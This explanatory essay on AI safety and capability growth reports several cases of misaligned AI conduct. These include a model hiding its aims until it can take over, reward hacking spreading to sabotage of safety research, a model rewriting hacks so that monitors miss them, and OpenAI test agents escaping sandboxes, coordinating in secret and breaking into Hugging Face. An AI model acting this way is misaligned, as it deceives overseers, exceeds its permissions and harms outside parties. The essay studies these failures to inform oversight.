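A catastrophe can also be sudden when capability grows smoothly, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in *Superintelligence* (2014). A weak AI whose aims conflict with people's has good reason to cooperate, since they would correct or stop it if it misbehaved. Once it is strong enough to succeed against them, it no longer has that reason. Bostrom called this change the treacherous turn. He imagined developers who learn over many years that smarter systems are safer, and who still rely on that pattern when it no longer holds.

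A simple calculation shows why the change could be abrupt. Suppose a model expects to get 80% of what it wants by cooperating, 100% if it attempts a takeover and succeeds, and nothing if the attempt fails. An attempt is worthwhile only when its chance of success is above 80%. A rise from 79% to 81% would barely show up in any test of ability, yet it would reverse the model's behaviour. Testing its behaviour more often wouldn't help, because the model would behave well in every test until it crossed that threshold. A developer would have to examine the model's internal workings or limit the harm it could do if it stopped cooperating. The argument assumes that the model is patient and judges its chances well. An overconfident model would try too early and give people a warning.

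In *AI 2027*, much of the speed comes from AI research itself. Each new model may be only modestly better than the last, and tests may measure it accurately, but new models arrive faster than people can understand them and fix the problems they find. Either slower development or faster testing would help. Speed can also combine with concealment, as when Agent-4 hides its aims while shortening the time people have to discover them.

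Concealment is hard to measure because a successful case leaves no record. The pace of AI progress is easier to measure, and recent measurements of it are relevant to both scenarios.

### How much a model can change between tests

The evaluation nonprofit METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, METR reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated on 20 November that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, and that public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

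If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then over *t* months it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*d*).

A developer that tests every *t* months could therefore miss up to that much growth just before each test.

| Time between tests | Growth at the older pace (doubling in 7 months) | Growth at the recent pace (doubling in 3.6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.1-fold | 1.2-fold |
| 3 months | 1.3-fold | 1.8-fold |
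| 6 months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| 12 months | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |

At the recent pace, growth that used to take six months takes three. Anthropic earlier switched from evaluating every three months to every six, which at today's doubling time would raise the growth between tests from 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold. A developer that wanted to catch every 1.5-fold rise would have to test about every two months. Starting from 27 hours, the trend leads to 48 hours after three months and about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after a year.

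Models arrive as separate releases, so actual steps can be larger than the curve implies. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, described one such step from early in the year. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about twelve. That is a 2.4-fold rise, compared with the 1.6-fold rise expected from the recent trend. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the record would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, and by March she thought that was much too conservative. She also warned against taking the twelve-hour figure literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the low end would mean hardly any improvement over Opus 4.5.

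### What the extrapolation assumes

Extending the line a year ahead assumes that whatever has driven the growth will continue and that the human times are right. When METR (2026) revised its tests in January, it had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated the results to allow for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. These results are fairly reassuring, because the doubling time matters more than the horizons for the interval between tests. However, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to more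 skilled people, which could change the doubling time.

A tenfold increase in task length may also add more difficulty at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 minutes, each doubling of task length adds roughly the same difficulty. The flat stretch below 30 minutes makes some past progress look more impressive than it was, but it doesn't explain why today's much longer horizons are still growing so fast.

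The largest assumption is that the tasks represent the work that matters. METR's tests are mostly software problems whose answers a computer can check, and companies can easily use such problems for reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research group, found faster progress on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but cautioned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify. Kinniment and colleagues also tested models on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

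Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks the usual charts are badly misleading about research in practice. He compared extrapolations of METR's results with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how their staff use AI. The extrapolated length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The length forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 110 times both companies' figures. He also found that OpenAI's internal figure was growing much more slowly than in either forecast. Critics replied that Naam had relied on an imperfect conversion between measures, that some of the real tasks may have been impossible, and that Anthropic, which had not published comparable data, may be far ahead of the companies he studied.

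Even if Naam is right about research, an AI that can complete long tasks with checkable results is enough to pose some dangers. Breaking into a computer system is one such task, since the intruder either gets in or doesn't. An agent that fails half the time may be able to try again, and an attacker may care little about the failures. Reliability and judgement matter much more for Agent-4's work, which depends on choosing good research directions.

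### Acceleration at Anthropic

The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from inside one company, Anthropic. *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Code output is an uncertain guide, because ten times the code might bring much less than ten times the progress. Anthropic also says that no AI can yet design and develop its own successor without people.

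To measure the progress directly, METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. The main published measurement, a combined score on many benchmarks, was growing 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, models tested every six months would make more than eleven months of progress at the old pace between tests. When METR included models from all developers, the 1.9 figure fell to 1.4.

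METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers had seen "signs of life". This AI is far less capable than Agent-4, but progress has already sped up while human researchers are still needed.

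Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers, which is a plausible reason, since a careful company would not want to give competitors a faster method. But the redactions also leave everyone else relying on METR's judgement about how little time they may have.

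Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model crosses it when Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. In a public report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compared this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators.

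On 10 November Anthropic stated in a financial filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier Anthropic had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible because the filing concerns the company's expected progress and the earlier statement concerns a single model. Basing a threshold on expectations is also sensible when the danger is speed, since a company that waited for confirmation would act late.

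Anthropic may have acted late anyway. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, nearly four months passed before Anthropic declared it. At the recent pace, that is long enough for the length of tasks that models can complete to double.

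Cotra argues that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in the speed of research work. Progress comes from more computing power and better algorithms. Suppose each used to supply half a unit of progress per year. If total progress doubles to two units and computing power still supplies half a unit, algorithms must supply one and a half, three times as much as before. If algorithms originally supplied two thirds of the total, the increase would be 2.5-fold. Cotra allows for an increase of 2- to 3-fold. Developing new algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model that weights these equally, algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour if computing power for experiments stays the same, so a threefold speed-up takes nine times the labour. Discoveries also get harder as researchers use up the easier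 ones, so Cotra guesses that AI now multiplies researchers' labour about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelvefold.

If better models then speed up research still more, the process compounds. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside forecasters, including the *AI 2027* team, have projected. The extrapolation depends on the gains from better models outpacing the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and the evidence that might settle this at Anthropic is largely redacted. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry on 12 September to slow down, while METR's staff were still at work in his company.

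### Whether there would be warning signs

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, accepts that models are improving quickly but doubts that they are heading toward either scenario. He gave his reasons in July 2026 in Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He finds *AI 2027* much more realistic than Sable, which relies more on a sudden jump in capability. He can't rule out a gradual route to takeover, but he expects that people would see warning signs along the way.

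Barak's main argument is that when current models fail, the failure is usually related to what they were asked to do. He calls this bounded misalignment. Models lie, cheat on tests and ignore instructions. They may satisfy the letter of a request but miss its purpose, or push so hard to fulfil it that they break an obvious rule. But they generally don't pretend to do one task while working towards an unrelated goal. Barak points to an OpenAI model that refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry; the summary of its reasoning filled 125 pages. He argues that models can evidently carry out long plans already, yet show no sign of scheming in the sense that the scenarios require.

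If he is right, companies can use AI to watch AI. Suppose three monitors each miss a fault 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three will miss it only 0.8% of the time, and adding monitors lowers that rate further. If the monitors share a goal and cover for one another, adding more doesn't help. Bounded misalignment also means that a company doesn't have to use a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, the way OpenBrain uses Agent-3. But independence is hard to achieve, because monitors with similar training may overlook the same faults even if they aren't colluding.

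Barak offers bounded misalignment as an impression, without defining it precisely or claiming that it will last. He concedes that tests for scheming will get harder as models learn more about their situation, and recommends monitoring throughout training so that developers catch scheming before models become good at it. His view and Bostrom's are hardest to tell apart by experiment on this point, because both predict that models will show no hidden goals today. Barak expects clumsy attempts at concealment to come before skilled ones, which is likely if ability grows gradually and models misjudge their chances. The Claude Mythos model that made its own answer worse to avoid suspicion may have been making such an attempt, though it was hiding a shortcut on its assigned task and showed no sign of a larger plan.

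Barak thinks bounded misalignment can still do great harm when companies give models important work. One of his examples is the use of AI in AI research. He describes this as one continuous process, rather than the separate generations of *AI 2027*, with misalignment changing as models help build their successors. He expects misalignment to either grow or shrink, because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed exactly level. He is optimistic that companies can make it shrink with enough effort and investment, without new discoveries, but says this remains to be seen.

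Eight days after Barak published the essay, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The incident can be read as support for his argument, because the agents went too far in pursuing an assigned test and had no hidden plan of their own. It could also make his argument less reassuring, because the warning sign was itself a real attack and came from a company that was testing for exactly that ability.

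## Training faults that passed the developer's checks

Barak's optimism depends on companies noticing faults while they are still small. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described training faults that got past their checks. None did catastrophic harm, but the accounts show what each company examined, what it overlooked and how long the fault lasted.

### A reversed sign in 2019

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 774 million weights, tiny by today's standards. One task was to continue a passage from a book in a positive and happy way. Paid labellers picked the best of four continuations, and the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model then scored about two million of GPT-2's attempts per run, and these scores served as the reward for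 reinforcement learning.

A model trained only to raise such a score soon stops writing English. When the researchers tried it with an automatic scorer, GPT-2 produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" They therefore subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)].

Here *x* is the passage, *y* is the continuation and *r* is the reward model's score. The symbol ρ is the probability the original GPT-2 gave the continuation, and π is the probability the model in training gives it. If training has made a continuation much more likely, the logarithm is large and the reward falls. The number β sets the strength of this penalty. Developers still typically use such a penalty, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), because a model trained only on the reward model's score may exploit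 the score's errors.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. On its own, that would have made the objective −r + β log(π/ρ), which rewards bad scores and also rewards drifting away from natural language. The result would have been gibberish. But the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The description fits a double reversal, in which the two changes cancelled for the penalty and left only the score upside down:

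R(bug) = −r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)].

This differs from the intended formula by a single sign. *The true story of how GPT-2 became maximally lewd*, a popular retelling by the pseudonymous Writer, attributes the incident to one minus sign, though OpenAI never published the faulty line of code.

A made-up example shows the effect of the surviving penalty. Suppose the original model writes an ordinary sentence 99.9% of the time, an offensive one 0.1% of the time and a given piece of gibberish with probability 10^-20. The reward model scores these 0, −4 and 0, and the penalty's strength, β, is 0.5. Under the intended formula, the best possible model gives each text a probability proportional to ρ × e^(r/β), where ρ is the text's probability under the original model and r is its reward. The fault reverses the exponent's sign, which multiplies the weight on offensive text by e^8, or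 about 3,000, and raises its share from 0.1% to about 75%. Gibberish stays extremely rare because its weight is still multiplied by ρ. If the penalty had become a bonus, training would have favored gibberish, which would have scored about 23 points from the bonus alone, compared with about 7.5 points in total for offensive text.

The labellers' instructions determined what kind of bad text the model produced. Labellers had to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive content as strongly negative, even when it expressed a positive attitude. Explicit text therefore got very low scores, so once the sign changed, the model was trained to produce it and soon wrote nothing else, even when given an innocent passage.

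OpenAI and its labelling contractor, Scale AI, checked the quality of the labels. Scale mixed in questions with known answers to catch careless workers, and five people answered 5% of the queries so that the researchers could measure agreement. These checks did not test whether the reward had the correct sign. The researchers were asleep during the run and found the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any labeller halt training, as Toyota's Andon cord lets a worker on the assembly line stop production. Labellers can see that something has gone badly wrong without knowing the code, provided they are reading the output during the run.

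Nishimori, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026) assume that reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way nobody intended, often comes from reversed signs on individual answers. The reward model misjudges a bad answer as better than average, so the update makes that answer more likely instead of less. They calculate the smallest change to the reward model that would cause this. A few such reversals among millions of correct updates would leave no obvious trace in the output, unlike a fault that makes a model turn everything into pornography.

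The 2019 project also had a less obvious fault. GPT-2 learned to summarise largely by copying. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles, though the researchers thought the human summaries were better. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) explains that labellers wanted to work quickly, and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the same labellers had supplied both the training signal and the final test, so a high score showed only that the model had learned to satisfy them.

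### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a similar problem on a much larger scale in April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of memory and a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores a candid answer 3 points above a flattering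 one, and each of two new signals scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. The candid answer still wins by a point if either new signal is added alone, but loses by a point if both are. Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on training from human feedback, suspects that reinforcement learning always pushes hardest on whichever objective is easiest to improve.

OpenAI checked the new model before release. Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Its safety evaluations dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users, so sycophancy fell largely outside them. In a trial with a small share of real users, people seemed to like the model. Some of the experienced staff who talked to it reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI weighed the unease of these few experts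 against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had been discussing the risk for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but that research had not reached the people approving releases. The company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) it was concerning that OpenAI had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

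The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. Among other things, it counted thumbs-up ratings, which the new reward signal had trained the model to earn, and asked people which answer they preferred. Success was therefore partly a sign that the training had worked as designed. The experts' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on users' approval. It is harder to judge how much weight that unease deserved, because OpenAI hasn't published how often its testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

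The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours, so the fault was removed about five days after the rollout began.

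Afterwards OpenAI changed its release process. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It gave hands-on testing more weight and planned early trials for volunteers. It also promised to announce small updates and their known limitations. It had released the sycophantic update without an announcement because it expected the effect to be subtle. These changes address the error directly, but they help less against a fault that expert testers don't notice and no one has thought to test for.

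### Cheating that spreads to sabotage

In hindsight, it is easy to see why rewarding approval produced a model that sought approval. *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, a November 2025 study by Anthropic, describes a less obvious effect of training. As a deliberate experiment, Anthropic trained a model that was not a product in a way that led it to cheat on coding tasks, and it became misaligned in other respects too. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, the AI researcher Owain Evans says that Anthropic's staff then ran the model in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to help with safety research on a real codebase, and it attempted sabotage.

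Emergent misalignment occurs when training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour of many kinds. Betley and colleagues first found it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on deliberately insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2026), Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues found it in a range of other conditions, including reinforcement learning on models that reason before answering. It therefore doesn't depend on one dataset or training method.

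One explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character in pretraining, and training that rewards cheating may strengthen the kind that would cheat. That kind of character would do other bad things as well. Evans describes a model that sometimes identified with a "bad boy persona" before it misbehaved, and an internal setting that researchers could adjust to make a model more or less evil. If this explanation is right, the damage from a badly designed coding task depends less on how serious the cheating is than on what kind of character would cheat that way.

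That suggests an unusual remedy called inoculation prompting. During training, the developer tells the model that the shortcut is acceptable in this task. The model may still learn to take the shortcut, but it learns to do so as a way of following instructions, so the training is less likely to strengthen a dishonest character. *AI safety at the frontier* (2026), a monthly digest of research, reports that inoculation prompting, mixing in other data, and ordinary fine-tuning to be helpful, honest and harmless each suppressed emergent misalignment on standard tests.

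A model can misbehave in long tasks with real tools, despite doing well on standard tests, if its safety training consisted mainly of other kinds of tasks. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Mythos Preview. In a 2026 risk update, the company acknowledged that it had not known how risky the model was when first deploying it internally. The most worrying behaviour appeared when staff used the model for complicated work, not in the company's evaluations. Monitoring during training had shown loosely similar reward hacking, but nobody could tell how it would carry over to real use. Anthropic thought an important cause was that the model's training had not covered complicated work of this kind.

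Anthropic then added training tasks that tempted the model to take more access than it had been given, make destructive deletions or go beyond its instructions. It rewarded the model only for avoiding this behaviour, not for finishing the task, so that the model had nothing to gain by hiding its misbehaviour better. This repair was better designed than Magma's. Anthropic also kept the tasks different from its evaluations, so that any improvement in the evaluations would have to come from the model generalising what it had learned.

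### Screening what the model learns from

A developer can also try to catch bad lessons before or while the model learns them. Anthropic has AI systems search its reinforcement learning data for reward hacks, and it tested part of this monitoring on examples known to be bad. The monitor caught about 90% of the realistic hacks often enough that staff would have treated them as a severe problem. It reliably caught all the datasets that earlier studies had used to cause emergent misalignment. It missed one hack in which a wrong answer was stated so confidently that the grader accepted it. It missed another because an inoculation prompt, which is meant to limit the harm from such hacks, had described the behaviour as permissible.

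Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to rewrite hacks that the monitor had caught, to make them harder to detect. Every hack still counted as a severe problem after one attempt, but about 40% no longer did after up to 50 attempts with access to the monitor's reasoning. Anthropic considers the second result unrealistically severe because it doesn't train its models against the monitor, so they get no practice at evading it. However, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

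In September 2026 Anthropic wrote that reward hacking becomes harder to reduce as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misaligned behaviour. According to the commentary *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, the company also paused its riskiest reinforcement learning because of what its models were learning from the data. OpenAI also had reason for concern, because reward hacking had led to the July break-in at Hugging Face.

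### Rewards that depended on the model's reasoning

Anthropic's reassurance about monitoring holds only if the company keeps its monitoring separate from its rewards. In a related case, it repeatedly failed to keep rewards separate from a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. That reasoning can reveal a plan to cheat. If the program that calculates rewards can read the reasoning and penalises such a plan, the model may, like Magma's Alex, learn only to hide the plan. Anthropic therefore aims to keep the chain of thought out of the reward.

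Anthropic disclosed in the Mythos Preview update that a technical error had exposed the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The affected tasks involved using a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small part of science and mathematics. The same error had affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it went unnoticed through the training of three models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* points out that Opus 4.6 also had a separate, much smaller error of the same kind, which Anthropic had found earlier. The reward for Claude Opus 4 had depended on its reasoning too, apparently because the company had not made clear that it wanted to avoid this.

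Further searching turned up more. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes revised estimates from the report Anthropic published in August. The company described these estimates, which count episodes it actually used in training, as lower bounds.

| Model | Estimated share of episodes with exposed reasoning | Chance that 100 random episodes include at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | 18% |
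| Claude Mythos Preview | 5.1% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2.7% | 94% |

The last column follows from the formula 1 − (1 − *p*)^100, where *p* is the share exposed. It bears on a criticism by Redwood Research, which estimates that one person could have noticed the large error in the earlier models with a few hours' work. Somebody could have read the exact input to the reward program for 100 random episodes. This would almost certainly have exposed the error in Mythos Preview, provided that the reader knew what to look for, but it would probably have failed for Opus 4.8. A 95% chance of finding an error that affects 0.2% of episodes requires about 1,500 samples. Redwood also proposes an automatic check that would work at that scale. The check changes only the reasoning and tests whether the reward changes. Redwood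 estimates that one person could have built a fairly reliable process in a couple of weeks.

How much the exposure changed the models is uncertain. One of Anthropic's tests measures whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 3.8% of attempts with long chains of thought, while earlier models almost never succeeded. Anthropic at first said it didn't know whether the error had significantly affected the model's reasoning. thezvi reads the August report as accepting that the error substantially reduced how far people can monitor that reasoning. Redwood's Ryan suspects that the accidents are not the main reason Claude models write down less of their thinking than OpenAI's. Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer itself, where the reward is supposed to apply, and the habits it learns there may carry over to its chain of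 thought. Redwood Research adds that Anthropic's safety argument didn't depend much on readable reasoning, and that Anthropic probably took more care over the parts that mattered more.

Anthropic has since introduced controls meant to bring exposure below 0.1% of episodes, according to a news report on Webull. It has also admitted that it found more sources of exposure after believing it had removed almost all of them.

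In another error from the August report, as with the labellers' rule about explicit text in 2019, material written to prevent bad behaviour ended up teaching it. Anthropic had written examples in which a model has already misbehaved, to teach it to own up. The model was supposed to learn only from the confession, but a bug gave the misbehaviour equal weight, so training taught it to do both. At that stage, the model was about twice as likely to continue bad behaviour that someone else had started as Mythos Preview had been at a comparable point. This time the staff noticed during training. Fixing the bug largely corrected the behaviour, but Anthropic still trained the final model, released as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from a point before the faulty data was introduced.

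### What would make such a fault catastrophic

When a coding error reversed GPT-2's reward, the model could only write obscene text. The online post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* asks what the same error might do in an AI far more capable than people, which could end up pursuing the outcomes its makers most wanted to avoid. Its writer had assumed that anything so bad would take a "negative miracle", and found the OpenAI incident unsettling because it had taken only a coding error.

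An exact repeat would probably be caught early, because a model that does the opposite of what people want will fail its first test unless it is capable enough to recognise the test and hide what it has learned. The faults most likely to reach the public are ones that improve test results, as flattery did, or leave them unchanged, as the exposed reasoning mostly did. Greater capability makes both kinds more dangerous. The same sycophancy that leads a chatbot to encourage a bad decision could lead a research agent to tell a company that its next model is safe when it is not. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes among its limitations the possibility that a model's capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If they do, a fault that was harmless in one model might do great harm in the next.

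Even a rare effect can do serious harm when a model has many users. If all 500 million weekly users had used the sycophantic GPT-4o, and it had led to serious injury for one in ten million of them, 50 people would have been hurt. OpenAI has published no such estimate, and such scattered injuries wouldn't count as a single incident under California's law. The harm an agent can do depends more on its access than on its number of users. One copy with permission to change a company's safety research could do more damage than millions of copies that only chat.

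How quickly a developer finds a fault matters most when the harm can't be undone. If a model harms people at a steady rate, finding the fault in half the time halves the total harm. OpenAI could end the GPT-4o episode in five days because it still had the previous version and restoring it stopped the behaviour. Restoring an old model would not recall a pathogen or shut down a copy running on someone else's computers. In those cases the developer has to find the fault before the model's first serious act, and three days of watching how people use the model would be too late.

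Some faults also carry over to later models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from older ones, so a habit of leaving things out of written reasoning could pass to models whose rewards never depended on that reasoning. Redwood Research expects such mistakes to become more likely as companies hand more of their development work to AI. Models that have learned to do well on whatever people might check may overlook errors that nobody is looking for.

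## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

In July 2026, faults in training and testing led hundreds of OpenAI agents to escape their sandboxes and break into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. The agents were taking a test of how well OpenAI's newest models could attack computer systems. OpenAI had not asked them to attack Hugging Face, and did not connect them with the attack until a week after it ended.

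Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. OpenAI published a technical report on the security failure and the training behind it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. Two METR staff and a Redwood Research researcher carried out the investigation. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, had invented the Magma scenario four years earlier.

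### The test and two months of warnings

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. The instructions rule out any other method. To find out the most its models could do, OpenAI switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its products and let some agents reason for far longer than customers can. It intended each agent to work alone, without open access to the internet.

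About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work well with other agents, and never planned to release it.

Willison (2026) compiled a timeline from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. It starts on 7 May, when OpenAI began training an experimental model. On 8 May, during this training, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent kept looking for a way around the restriction. On 12 May, another agent that lacked a file left a note asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became an improvised message board.

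| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Used the message board and reached the internet without permission | An OpenAI team noticed both |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software service | A security tool raised an alert; OpenAI's responders let the test continue |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service and caused an outage | OpenAI found the intrusion and took the service offline |
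| 7 July | Began a new round of tests | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI did not notice |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face shut them out on the 13th |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion |
| 19 July | Took control of a research cluster at OpenAI | An alert led OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
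| 20–21 July | | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, told Hugging Face, then told the public |

People at OpenAI therefore had three chances to recognise the problem before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the alert of 27 June. Responders had traced the suspicious activity to agents that were using a message board to move through the network, yet on-call staff decided the test could continue. The section on engineering methods discusses this decision further.

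Accounts differ on how much OpenAI understood when it restarted the tests on 7 July. After the Black Hat talk, Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had cleared the message board and believed it had fixed the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had discovered the messages and revoked the agents' ability to post them. OpenAI later said that rebuilding the service had erased the board as a side effect, and that the leaders handling the outage did not know that the board existed or why it mattered.

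If the press version is right, OpenAI resumed testing agents it knew had been coordinating, whereas OpenAI's version implies that the people who knew about the coordination failed to tell the people in charge. The repair fits OpenAI's version better, because it dealt with passwords, permissions and a software flaw, as an ordinary security repair would.

It also left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents had both the message board and unintended internet access. When the tests resumed, its agents took about a day to set up a new board.

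### From a request for help to 700 attackers

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. One of them concluded that nobody could solve its task in the intended way, and on 8 July it asked for ideas, starting what became the main message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted over a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

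The agents began to divide up the work. An agent with a large remaining budget handed out hundreds of assignments, and some recipients delegated parts of theirs. METR randomly sampled 30 agents and found that 9 had received work that originated with that agent. The agents developed rules for pausing, vetoing and claiming tasks, but they also ignored one another's requests and overwrote one another's work.

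On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials that users had accidentally exposed online. Early the next morning it extracted private information from one of the company's servers and told the others. METR identified 533 agents that were already established on the board, and over 90% of them quickly joined in. About 700 agents eventually took part.

Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face server, they took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines. They ran commands on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal messaging system.

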